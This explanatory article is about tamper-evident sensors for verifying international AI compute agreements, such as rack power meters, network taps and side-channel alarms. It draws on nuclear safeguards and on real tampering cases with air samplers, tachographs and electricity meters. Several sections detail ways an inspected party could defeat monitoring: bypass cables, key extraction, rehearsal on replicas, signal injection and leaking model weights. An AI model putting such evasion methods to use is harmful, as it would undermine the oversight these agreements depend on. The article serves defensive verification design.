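# Tamper-Evident Sensors for Verification: Protecting Measuring Devices That the Inspected Party Hosts

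## What a verification sensor does and what tamper evidence means

A verification sensor is a measuring device that one party to an agreement relies on to check what another party does at its own site. An electricity meter on a rack of AI chips or a camera over a pond of spent nuclear fuel can serve this purpose. The device may sit for months in a building where the inspected party controls the doors, the wiring and the staff, and that party may want the readings to be false. Tamper-evident design is meant to make the readings credible anyway, by making interference leave a sign that an inspector can find later.

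Writers on AI agreements call the inspected party the prover and the party that relies on the readings the verifier. Nuclear writers usually say "host" for the prover and "monitor" or "inspectorate" for the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative verification, where the prover takes an active part and tries to show that it complies. A hosted sensor is a cooperative measure. Under some agreements each state would be both prover and verifier, so each would have to accept the same sensors it asks the other to host.

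A reading can be trusted only if the device is the one the parties agreed on, is still intact, and is exposed to the real quantity. Exposure is the easiest of these to overlook, because even a perfect device can fail it. Every sensor has a transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical or optical signal, and the transducer responds only to what reaches it. If the prover runs a second power cable around a meter, which engineers call a bypass, the meter still works correctly but reads too low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators as well as using meters.

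Both sides care whether the device is the agreed one. The verifier checks that it is genuine and works as agreed, which is called equipment authentication. The prover worries that the device hides a microphone or a means of sabotage, so it does its own check, called equipment certification, that the device is safe to host. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both parties vet, with the prover free to scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

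### How nuclear inspectors came to leave instruments behind

The practice of leaving instruments at an inspected site comes mainly from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives assurance that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The basic method is accountancy, in which inspectors count and measure the material and compare the result with the operator's books. Each measurement holds only for the day it is made, so inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge between visits. This is an unbroken record showing that nobody has altered an item since the last check, and it lets inspectors repeat the measurement less often. By the agency's figures for 2009, inspectors made 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, fewer than four per facility, while the agency had 1,133 surveillance cameras in place and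 verified about 28,000 seals. Unattended instruments run for long periods with no inspector present, and some send their data off site. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), their use expanded because they kept safeguards effective while lowering the overall cost. They had to be highly reliable, and because their data crossed transmission lines that the agency did not secure, the agency needed proof of where the data came from.

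### Hashes, keys and signatures

That proof comes from cryptography. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short number from it, often 256 bits long. The same data always give the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. A party can therefore use a hash to commit to a file before revealing it. If the prover gives the verifier the hash of a file in March and the file itself in June, the verifier can recompute the hash to check that the file is the same one. Until June the verifier learns almost nothing about the contents, unless they are predictable enough to guess and check against the hash.

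A hash alone does not show who computed it, so the sensor also needs a key, a long number that it keeps secret. In a digital signature scheme, the sensor holds a private key and the verifier holds a matching public key. The sensor computes a signature from the private key and the hash of the reading. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If each signed record also contains the time and a running count, the verifier can detect missing records as well as altered ones. A measurement with such proof is called an authenticated reading. Signing does not hide the reading, so the IAEA may also encrypt it when a state wants confidentiality.

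A valid signature shows that something holding the private key signed this exact number, but not that the number is true. Someone who opens the sensor and copies the key can sign any reading from then on, and someone who alters the signal between the transducer and the processor can make the sensor sign a false value with its genuine key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names key extraction as the main security problem for a related idea, AI chips that report their own location. The value of the cryptography therefore depends on the physical security of the sensor's enclosure.

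### Evidence, resistance and response

The box can be protected in several ways. A jam jar whose lid pops up after the first opening is tamper-evident, because anyone can open it but the buyer will notice. A bank safe is tamper-resistant, because a burglar needs time and tools to get through its steel. A cash-transport case that sprays its banknotes with ink when a thief forces it is tamper-responsive, because it detects the attack and acts on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes electronic responses that range from deleting stored secrets, known as zeroization, to permanent self-destruction. Products often combine these protections.

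*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) uses a stricter definition, which requires "non-erasable, unambiguous evidence of access or entry" ("tamper-indicating" means the same as "tamper-evident"). An infrared detector in a room returns to normal once the intruder leaves, so it counts as evidence only if it writes an authenticated log of the event. Scratches on a casing may be ambiguous, because ordinary work in an industrial plant can also cause them, leaving the inspector unable to tell an accident from an attack. The survey also distinguishes devices on an opening, such as seals, from tamper-indicating enclosures, which show penetration anywhere on their surface or in their volume. Such an enclosure would show a hole drilled through its side wall, which a seal on the lid would not reveal.

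Evidence of tampering can be enough for verification because the verifier has to decide whether to believe a record. If an inspector finds a broken seal, the verifier can discard the readings taken since the last good inspection and treat the break itself as a finding. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. Tampering that leaves traces then gains the prover little, at least if the prover is a covert adversary, one that cheats only when it expects not to be caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that protection against lesser attackers has to make circumvention cost more than compliance, while protection against states has to leave detectable evidence.

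Tamper evidence is not enough when the aim is to prevent future misuse. If a state removes the lock from an AI chip built not to run forbidden workloads, it has a working chip, and proof of the removal does not stop the next training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends that a device erase its data and keys when the aim is to protect confidential data. When the aim is to prevent later misuse, it recommends that tampering permanently disable the chip before the attacker can disable the guarantee. A power meter has no dangerous capability to destroy, but it does hold a signing key. A prover who copied that key without leaving a trace could forge readings indefinitely, which is a good reason to make even a sensor meant only to provide evidence erase its key when somebody opens it.

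Tamper evidence is also useful only if someone inspects it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a clear limit to how thorough on-site inspections of AI hardware could be, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing tamper protections may prove insufficient for high-stakes international use. Both works mainly concern AI chips and the hardware attached to them, which are hard to enclose because cooling and very fast data links have to pass through the enclosure wall. A meter needs neither, so the warning probably applies less strongly to it, though how much less is an open question.

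### The devices proposed for AI data centres

According to Baker and colleagues, an agreement on large-scale AI would have to establish that the prover's declared uses of its chips are accurate and within the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones. They describe six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance largely on its own, and several together would compensate for one another's failures.

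| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips record traces of their own work | Severe security problems; chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements, compared with declared work | Methods for inferring computation are incomplete |
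| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals sources | Third parties can hardly check it |

Hosted sensors make up the network-tap and analog layers, and many of these devices are still at the design stage. The personnel layers still matter to a sensor designer, because a prover needs people to defeat a sensor, and those people may reveal the attempt.

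A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data crossing a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier, while the prover stores the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the declared work without showing it to the verifier. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of detection, however much traffic there is in total. Taps at this boundary make it hard to get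 the results of a secret computation out unrecorded, but they do not prevent the computation itself.

Taps between the servers or chips would show more, but the data rates there are very high. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so it would have to sample the traffic or process it on the spot. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, considers taps at the outer boundary the most viable and puts their upfront cost below 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost.

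Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Their purpose is compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work explains nearly all the computing the chips did. The simplest version counts active chip-hours with electricity meters and compares them with

declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

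where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. To take invented round figures, suppose the prover declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can do 10¹⁵ per second. At 50 per cent utilisation the run explains about 560,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 800,000, some 240,000 are unaccounted for. But an honest prover whose software reaches only 35 per cent utilisation would also use about 800,000 hours. The meter can be exactly right and the conclusion still uncertain, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest helping provers reach the efficiency that the verifier assumes.

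Other versions use more of the physical data. The verifier could estimate operations directly from power draw. Because the energy each operation takes varies with the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature, the verifier would also want thermal readings and perhaps magnetic ones. It could also compare the pattern of power draw over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

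Cameras would show whether anyone removes chips or touches the other verification equipment. Scher and Thiergart regard having inspectors count chips and set up cameras as a low-tech option that states could use immediately, if inspectors had physical access. Baker and colleagues consider cameras a supplement because they can't show what a chip computes.

Alarms for hidden transmissions guard against data bypassing the cable taps by radio, by sound or along the power line. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes receivers that search for signals that should not be present, together with metal enclosures, jamming noise and unannounced inspections. The design tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying out a 70-billion-parameter model stored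 at one byte per parameter would take more than three years. The paper estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored cluster, though this estimate rests on a three-week literature survey.

### Why put the sensor outside the chip?

Baker and colleagues object to having the AI chips do the reporting, because the same chip would then both run the work and verify it. They grant that this is possible in principle and would give the clearest view of the computation. But the chip's designers have commercial reasons to favour speed over security, the verifier may distrust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate device can be simple, can come from a supply chain chosen for security, and can be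 installed in existing data centres.

Cankaya and colleagues take the separation further by avoiding any processor that both sides must trust. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light between two fibres, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is being sent.

The drawback of measuring from outside the chips is that the verifier has to infer what they did, with error bars that may be wide. Narrowing them might take one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of devices. Baker and colleagues also concede that dedicated security hardware has a poor record of its own. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* presents the rival approach of extending the security functions already inside chips to cover a whole data centre. That proposal still adds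 tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, and those cameras would sit in the prover's building like any other hosted sensor.

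## Deciding whom the sensor must withstand and how much tampering matters

A threat model is a written account of who might interfere with a sensor, what they could reach, what they would gain, and how much interference the verifier can tolerate. It comes before choosing seals or enclosures, because each stops only some attackers at some points of access.

In this example, a hall holds 1,000 racks of AI chips, each drawing 120 kW at full load. The verifier has fitted a sealed power sensor to every rack and another to the main feeder, the cable that supplies them all. Cooling has its own supply, so the feeder carries 120 MW when every rack is busy. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the same 120 kW load for the GB200 NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA introduced in 2024. The specification in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* allows up to 130 kW and implies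 72 AI chips per rack, so a hall of 1,000 such racks holds 72,000 chips. The prover has declared some racks idle. If it secretly trains a forbidden model on them, it needs their sensors to read low.

### Following the signal from cable to database

A reading passes through a chain of parts before anyone relies on it, and the prover needs to corrupt only one of them.

| Link in the chain | Class of interference | Effect | Kind of defence |
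|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity (power reaching the rack) | Bypass or false input | A correct reading of the wrong thing | Wiring inspections; comparison with the feeder |
| Transducer | Substitution or altered calibration | Readings too low by a steady factor | Enclosure around the transducer; recalibration |
| Analogue wire | Substitution of the signal | A genuine signature on a false value | Short wire inside the enclosure |
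| Converter (turns the signal into numbers) | Disturbance of its reference voltage or timing | Wrong numbers from a correct signal | Same enclosure; built-in test signals |
| Processor | Altered firmware or induced faults | A false value before signing | Signed firmware; fault detectors |
| Key | Copying | Forged readings from any device | Erasure when someone opens the sensor |
| Clock | Resetting or slowing | Genuine readings with the wrong time | Running counts; the verifier's own time of receipt |
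| Link to the verifier | Deletion, delay or replay | Gaps, or old readings in place of new ones | Signatures and running counts |
| Verifier's database | Intrusion or a bribed insider | False records after honest delivery | Signed copies in several hands |

Signatures protect only the lower rows. The instrument needs physical protection, as Skogmo noted in *TRACE* (1989), which describes an authenticated camera housing from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. For a rack sensor, the simplest solution is to put everything from the transducer to the key inside one small enclosure, although the quantity being measured has to stay outside.

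Myre and Eaton, in *A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection*, analyzed a similar chain in a nuclear surveillance system, where two cameras sent pictures over cables to a recording cabinet. They judged the cables perhaps the most vulnerable part, because someone could substitute a different picture on a bare cable without leaving a trace. The system therefore monitored its cables for breaks, short circuits and taps, and wrote coded letters into the recorded video when it detected one. It could also distinguish a camera that had stopped sending from one that had been covered with a cloth.

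A map of the signal alone would miss the sensor's power supply and surroundings. Myre and Eaton's system had a battery and recorded how often and for how long the facility's power failed, in case someone was using the mains to disable it. They also warned that tampering by exposing equipment to conditions beyond its rated range can look like poor reliability. Their housings held radiation detectors and labels that recorded excessive heat and humidity. A rack sensor sits beside 120 kW of heat, so recording its own temperature would be well worthwhile.

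The map also needs to cover time, because the prover's access changes over the device's life. If both states help to design the sensor, either could argue for a feature whose weakness only it understands. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a state steering an enclosure design towards one that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat. At the factory, an insider could alter every unit at once, and hidden flaws in chips are very hard to find. During shipping, someone could swap a sensor for a look-alike, or open it before the verifier has recorded what its intact seals look like. An installer could fit a genuine sensor to the wrong cable or set the wrong scale. Servicing gives people a legitimate reason to open the sensor, and the prover can arrange a breakdown to make it necessary. After disposal, an old sensor may still hold a valid key, and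 someone could reuse its casing for a counterfeit.

The same work also points out that a cheating prover might tamper with a few sensors and report them lost when an inspector asks for them. The verifier should therefore count a missing sensor as compromised, at least until the prover produces it.

### How capable is the attacker?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari sorts attackers of AI chips into three tiers. Commercial actors want to escape licence costs or reporting duties and mostly attack software and firmware. Well-resourced non-state groups can add selective physical attacks, such as inferring a chip's secret key from small changes in its power draw. States have semiconductor laboratories that can probe or edit a single chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore regards supply-chain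 compromise as the more serious state threat, because it can put one backdoor into a whole production run.

That reassurance applies poorly to power sensors. To defeat a restriction built into chips, the prover has to work on every chip it wants to misuse, but it can hide a rack of 72 chips by falsifying one sensor. Hiding ten racks would mean falsifying ten sensors, which a good laboratory could do one at a time. A sensor for this hall therefore has to show evidence of careful tampering with a single unit, as well as resist flaws planted at the factory.

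Nuclear safeguards engineers assumed a highly capable opponent from early on. Myre and Eaton's attacker has considerable time, nearly unlimited resources, and knows or can learn the details of the design. Protection that depends on keeping the design secret is weak against such an attacker. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya makes the equivalent assumption for AI agreements, that the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced hacking capability in the world.

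Such a prover can also build replicas of the verification equipment, try attacks on them in secret, and use only the reliable ones on the real system, as Cankaya notes. Open designs and sample devices that the prover can take apart make replicas easier to build, but the verifier can't simply withdraw them, because the prover needs them for its own checks. AI systems speed up this preparation, since by 2026 they find software flaws much faster than unaided human specialists. A judgement that a sensor is secure enough therefore goes out of date. In a survey of physical protection for computers, Weingart said that any such evaluation depends on when it was made and should be repeated periodically. He noted that FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, was due for re-evaluation every five years, which now looks slow.

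The prover's task is still harder than breaking one device. The verifier will notice if a sensor stops reporting, so the prover must keep it producing plausible readings. In the example hall, those readings must agree with the feeder, the declared work and any other monitoring, and the prover has to pass all of these checks at every attempt.

Cankaya would have the verifier continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of its own equipment. Inspectors would check random samples of seals and simple analogue parts. Each party would distrust any processor it did not make at home, even after inspection. He doubts that anyone will soon make a device that reveals all tampering by a top-level attacker without guards or cameras around it. Nuclear inspectors do leave sealed instruments alone for months, so his approach may be too strict for a simple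 power sensor. But a threat model should specify whether the sensor must work without guards or cameras, because an attacker who defeats a camera also defeats any protection that depends on it.

### When the chance of detection is enough

A verifier can manage without perfect protection against a covert adversary, which may cheat in any way it likes but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell defined this kind of adversary precisely in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which studied cryptographic protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the protocol while trying to learn more than they should, or that some parties will do anything at all. The first assumption is often too weak, and the second makes protocols inefficient. The covert adversary lies between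 the two, and Aumann and Lindell thought it described much business, political and diplomatic behaviour.

Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it. This gives a one-half chance of exposing a false copy, which rises to nine-tenths if nine of ten copies are opened. Opening randomly chosen sensors works on the same principle. The probability has to be conditional on cheating, because a party that cheats on 1 per cent of occasions can be caught on at most 1 per cent of all occasions, however good the checks are.

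How high the probability must be depends on the stakes. Let G be the prover's gain from cheating successfully, L its loss if the verifier catches it, and p the probability that this happens. If a caught cheat gains nothing, its expected return is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating does not pay when

p > G ÷ (G + L).

p must exceed 20 per cent if the loss is four times the gain, and 50 per cent if the two are equal.

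However, a prover caught cheating may keep its gain. An inspector who finds an altered sensor in June cannot undo a training run that finished in April. The expected return is then G − pL, and deterrence requires p > G ÷ L. With a loss four times the gain, the threshold rises only to 25 per cent, but if the prover could gain more than it could lose, no probability of detection is high enough to deter it. Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction. One of their definitions lets a cheat learn the other side's secrets even when caught, and a stricter one does not. Which case applies to a sensor depends on how soon the verifier learns of the tampering.

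Deterrence depends on the prover's own estimate of p, which rehearsal on replicas can lower. Suppose each quarterly inspection has a 5 per cent chance of exposing an altered sensor. Five inspections would then have about a 23 per cent chance of exposing it, but only if the chances are independent. They may not be, because a prover whose altered sensor passes one kind of examination on the bench has good reason to expect it to pass the same examination every quarter. The prover can't rehearse the verifier's random choice of sensor and date, or an inspection method it has never seen, so that part of the deterrent should hold up best.

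The covert model also assumes that the prover fears exposure. A state ready to break the agreement openly no longer fears it, and a state may well start in secret and stop hiding once it is far enough ahead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats states as covert adversaries when the purpose is verification, on the ground that open violation leaves nothing to verify. That seems right, but the sensor can still give warning of an open violation, and the warning is more useful the earlier it comes.

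A party that can blame a malfunction is harder to deter. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a caught cheat could blame the result on an anomaly. Physical equipment can't meet that standard. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was a cheat, a stray cosmic ray or a software error. If the prover can explain away half of the detections, the effective detection probability p is half the nominal one, and a sensor that needed a p of 20 per cent now needs 40 per cent. Treating every fault as a violation would be no better, since false accusations would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the normal pattern of false alarms by testing, and to agree beforehand how they will settle disputes over the cause.

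Evidence that convinces outsiders raises L as well as p. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model by giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating, which it can publish and which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that public exposure is so much stronger a deterrent that even a small chance of detection would be enough. A signed tamper record might deter tampering with a sensor in the same way, provided other states accept that the signing key was safe.

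The historical evidence that imperfect inspection deters violations is mixed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement where impromptu inspections made secret violations less attractive. The example is awkward because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining. The same work also mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a company with a great deal to lose judged the risk acceptable and dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass official tests.

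### How many racks would matter?

Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, but he does not say how large it would have to be to matter. Proposed agreements differ on this by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit computing. Among those four, the lowest threshold for banning training is 10²⁴ operations and the highest is 10²⁷.

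These limits can be converted into numbers of racks. FiberMall, a seller of network equipment, puts the peak speed of an NVL72 rack at about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, one rack would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 129 days. The last column below gives the number of randomly chosen rack sensors an inspector would have to open to have at least a 20 per cent chance of finding an altered one. This assumes that there is one altered sensor per hidden rack and that the inspector never misses the signs of tampering.

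| Racks hidden | Share of the hall | Operations in 129 days | What the amount means | Sensors to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10²⁴ | Reaches the lowest proposed ban | 200 |
| 10 | 1% | 10²⁵ | Reaches the ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 22 |
| 28 | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | About 2,000 chips, the low end of "large-scale" for Baker and colleagues | 8 |
| 100 | 10% | 10²⁶ | Ten times the level at which two proposals start regulating | 3 |
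| 1,000 | 100% | 10²⁷ | Reaches the highest proposed ban | 1 |

Under the strictest proposal, even a single rack matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and one NVL72 rack equals about 182 of them. Monitoring of training would begin at 10²² operations, which the rack would reach in 31 hours. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, which would take the rack 13 days. Deterring cheating on this scale by inspection alone would require the verifier to open a fifth of the sensors at each inspection, so the sensors would need to report tampering themselves. If the concern is a frontier training run using dozens of racks, a handful of random inspections might be enough.

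The feeder sensor helps only with the larger cases. If it is accurate to, say, 1 per cent, its error is up to 1.2 MW, the power drawn by ten racks. A prover hiding one rack could ignore it, but a prover hiding 100 would also have to falsify the feeder reading or bring in power from elsewhere. A prover could also cheat without hiding any particular rack, by making all 1,000 rack sensors read 1 per cent low. The missing power would again equal that of ten racks and fall within the feeder sensor's error. This would require a flaw common to every sensor, probably introduced at the factory or through the firmware. An inspector who opened any one of the sensors might see nothing wrong with it, even though all of them had been altered.

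The tolerable amount will probably shrink, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given capability. Baker and colleagues also suggest a safety margin, since a small violation at declared sites and another at hidden ones can add up to a large one. A power sensor could not detect some violations at any scale. In Cankaya's hardest case, a prover secretly puts an approved model to a forbidden use, which could draw exactly the power the prover declared, so he relies on network taps for this case.

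### What the prover has to fear

The prover needs its own threat model, in which the verifier is the attacker. Cankaya assumes that the verifier is also a government working with its companies, and that it wants the prover's model weights, code and training data. The verifier's equipment could leak them through the authorised data link or a hidden channel such as radio, or corrupt inspectors could help the verifier get them. The prover might guard against corrupt inspectors by insisting on inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another.

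A power sensor that works as intended can still reveal too much, because a detailed trace of power over time reflects the work the chips are doing. The prover can reduce this by limiting how often the sensor reports. One 16-bit reading a minute from each of the 1,001 sensors comes to about 270 bits per second for the whole hall, not counting signatures. Cankaya observes that a malicious device could also send one bit each time it fails on purpose, so he wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate.

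The other worry is sabotage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes verification hardware that disrupts AI chips at a signal or a set time, or that introduces subtle errors, and compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A power sensor that clamps around a cable could do little of this kind of damage. A sensor that the rack's current passes through could cut the power, and 1,000 of them acting together could cut off 120 MW at once. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such devices off the internet, which makes it hard for the verifier to collect secrets or command many devices at the same time. Inspectors would read the logs on site, under the prover's supervision.

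That protection delays when the verifier learns of tampering. If nobody sees a tamper record until the next visit, a prover that cheats just after an inspection has months to finish a training run and keep the result. A possible compromise is a link that can carry only an alarm, which Cankaya specifies for the sensors that detect hidden radio and acoustic signals. The prover gives up very little information, and the verifier learns of an attack while it can still respond.

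## Making sure the sensor measures the real quantity

A sensor can be the agreed device, with its seals unbroken and its readings correctly signed, and still report a false number. Its enclosure protects only what is inside, and the prover controls what is outside. In the hall of 1,000 racks, the prover could make a busy rack look idle by changing the conditions around the sensor, so that what reaches it no longer represents the rack. It could also add a signal that the transducer can't distinguish from the real one, or bypass the sensor. None of these methods requires breaking a seal, so an inspector who examines the seals will find nothing wrong.

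### Changing the surroundings

In early 2016, local environmental officials in Xi'an, in north-west China, stuffed cotton into the samplers of air-quality stations in their own districts. An air sampler pumps in outside air and measures the particles in it. Cotton in the airway restricts the flow and catches particles, so the instrument measures air cleaner than the air outside.

The station in Chang'an district was run much like a hosted sensor. According to a case brief from InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, it sent its data automatically to a national centre every hour. A company from another city maintained it for the environment ministry, and the rules forbade unauthorised access. But when the station moved to a new roof that February, a local official got hold of its key and memorised the password. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution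 Readings* (2018) counts 28 acts of tampering in February and early March.

The national centre noticed the fraud from the readings. On the evening of 5 March, the Chang'an station's reading for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell by 41 per cent in three hours, from 361 to 213, while readings at nearby stations rose by 14 per cent on average. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped by 127 per cent in an hour while those nearby barely changed. One station in Yanliang, another district of the city, recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre when others in the district recorded more than four times as much. Caixin reported that an official there had carried the samplers to a spot that the security cameras did not cover. The five Chang'an defendants received prison sentences of 15 to 22 months, but the ministry had already used the false data in its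 rankings of 74 cities.

The prover may be able to skew readings without touching the instrument. Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) mentions that the environmental authority in Hanzhong, another city in the province, sprayed water. Spraying can reduce the dust around a sampler's inlet without altering the sampler.

Comparing the sensor with its neighbours worked in Xi'an because smog covers a whole district and the other stations were giving accurate readings. It would work less well in the example hall, because a rack that the prover has declared idle should draw less power than the one beside it, and the prover has access to every rack. The verifier needs a comparison whose expected result doesn't depend on what the prover declares.

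### Injecting signals into the transducer

A tachograph records when a lorry is moving, so that the authorities can check whether its driver has taken the required rests. Its motion sensor typically sits at the gearbox and produces a pulse whenever a tooth on a turning gear changes the magnetic field. A strong magnet nearby can swamp those changes, so that the pulses stop and the tachograph records a moving lorry as standing still.

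Trans.info's *Lorry 'rested' while driving* describes how police near Santiago in Spain stopped a moving lorry whose tachograph was recording rest, and found a magnet attached near the gearbox. At a test centre, the tachograph kept recording rest with the magnet in place and worked normally once examiners removed it. An inspector who arrived after the driver had removed the magnet would therefore have found nothing wrong with the sensor.

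Interference can also come from the current that an instrument is measuring. The University of Twente reported tests by Frank Leferink and colleagues on nine electronic household electricity meters manufactured between 2004 and 2014. Five read much too high, by up to 582 per cent in some set-ups, or nearly seven times the true consumption. Two read 30 per cent too low. The worst errors came from dimmers combined with energy-saving and LED bulbs, which draw current in an erratic pattern instead of a smooth wave.

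The meters that read high contained a Rogowski coil, and those that read low contained a Hall sensor. A Rogowski coil is wound around the cable, and its output depends on how fast the current changes, so the meter's electronics have to add up that output over time to recover the current. A sudden jump in current produces a large spike in the output, which may overload the electronics and spoil the sum. A Hall sensor responds to the strength of the magnetic field around the cable. The meters with Hall sensors may have read low because the sensor or its electronics reacted too slowly to capture all of a short, sharp pulse.

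All the household meters had valid certificates, and the standard test would not have exposed their wrong readings because it leaves out appliances that distort the current. The low readings matter more to a verifier than the high ones. Under-reading by 30 per cent would hide 36 kW of a 120 kW rack's power draw, and the prover, who chooses the load in a data centre, could choose one that causes this error. A purpose-built rack sensor need not have the same weaknesses as a household meter, but its calibration should include the waveforms that the racks' power supplies produce, and some that are considerably more distorted.

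Radio waves can have a similar effect. The wire between the transducer and the converter acts as an antenna, and an amplifier that is not perfectly linear can turn the resulting rapid oscillation into a steady offset. After conversion, the offset looks like a change in power.

### Shields, filters and a second kind of sensor

A metal or magnetic shield weakens stray fields before they reach the transducer, and a short wire to the converter picks up less interference. A filter can then remove frequencies that a real load would never produce. Shielding is incomplete because the measured cable has to pass through the shield, and a filter cannot remove a false signal at the same frequencies as the real one. A filter that blocks too much will also make the meter miss power that distorted currents carry.

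The European Union faced these limits when it responded to the use of magnets to tamper with tachographs. The European Commission issued *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) after its research centre studied attacks on the digital tachograph. From October 2012, the regulation's main provisions on magnets required a motion sensor either to have a sensing element that magnetic fields do not affect, or to react to a disturbing field so that the tachograph recorded a fault. The tachograph also had to check the motion sensor against at least one independent source of motion data. If the sensor reported zero speed while the other source showed motion for more than a minute, the tachograph recorded a conflict.

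The tachograph had to keep the longest conflict for each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five longest of the past year. A driver who removed the magnet before a roadside check would still leave a record of having used it. Later EU rules required the second source to be a satellite-positioning receiver. The 2009 regulation did not require older tachographs to be replaced if they still worked. Police continue to find magnets, although Trans.info says modern tachographs are harder to manipulate.

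A second sensor is most useful when it relies on different physics from the first, because the prover then has to produce two false readings that agree. In the Twente tests, distorted currents caused meters with Rogowski coils and meters with Hall sensors to err in opposite directions. Comparing readings from both sensors in a single meter might have revealed the error.

The heat carried away by cooling water provides a check on the power meter that does not depend on electrical measurements. If all of a rack's 120 kW went into water flowing at 2.9 litres per second, the water would warm by about 10 °C. A meter reading 30 per cent low would show 84 kW, which would warm the water by only 7 °C. Even a fairly crude pair of thermometers would reveal the three-degree discrepancy, but not a 1 per cent error. The check also needs a flow meter that the prover has not altered.

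### Random test signals

Another defence is to send out a signal that the prover can't predict and check whether the reading responds as it should. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin et al., 2016) presents a scheme of this kind, called PyCRA, for active sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back, as radar does. The sensor switches its emission off at random moments. The measured object has no signal of its own, so the returning signal should die away too. An attacker sending a false echo has to notice the silence and stop, which takes time because no physical transmitter can drop to zero instantly. Any signal left over during that delay shows that someone is interfering.

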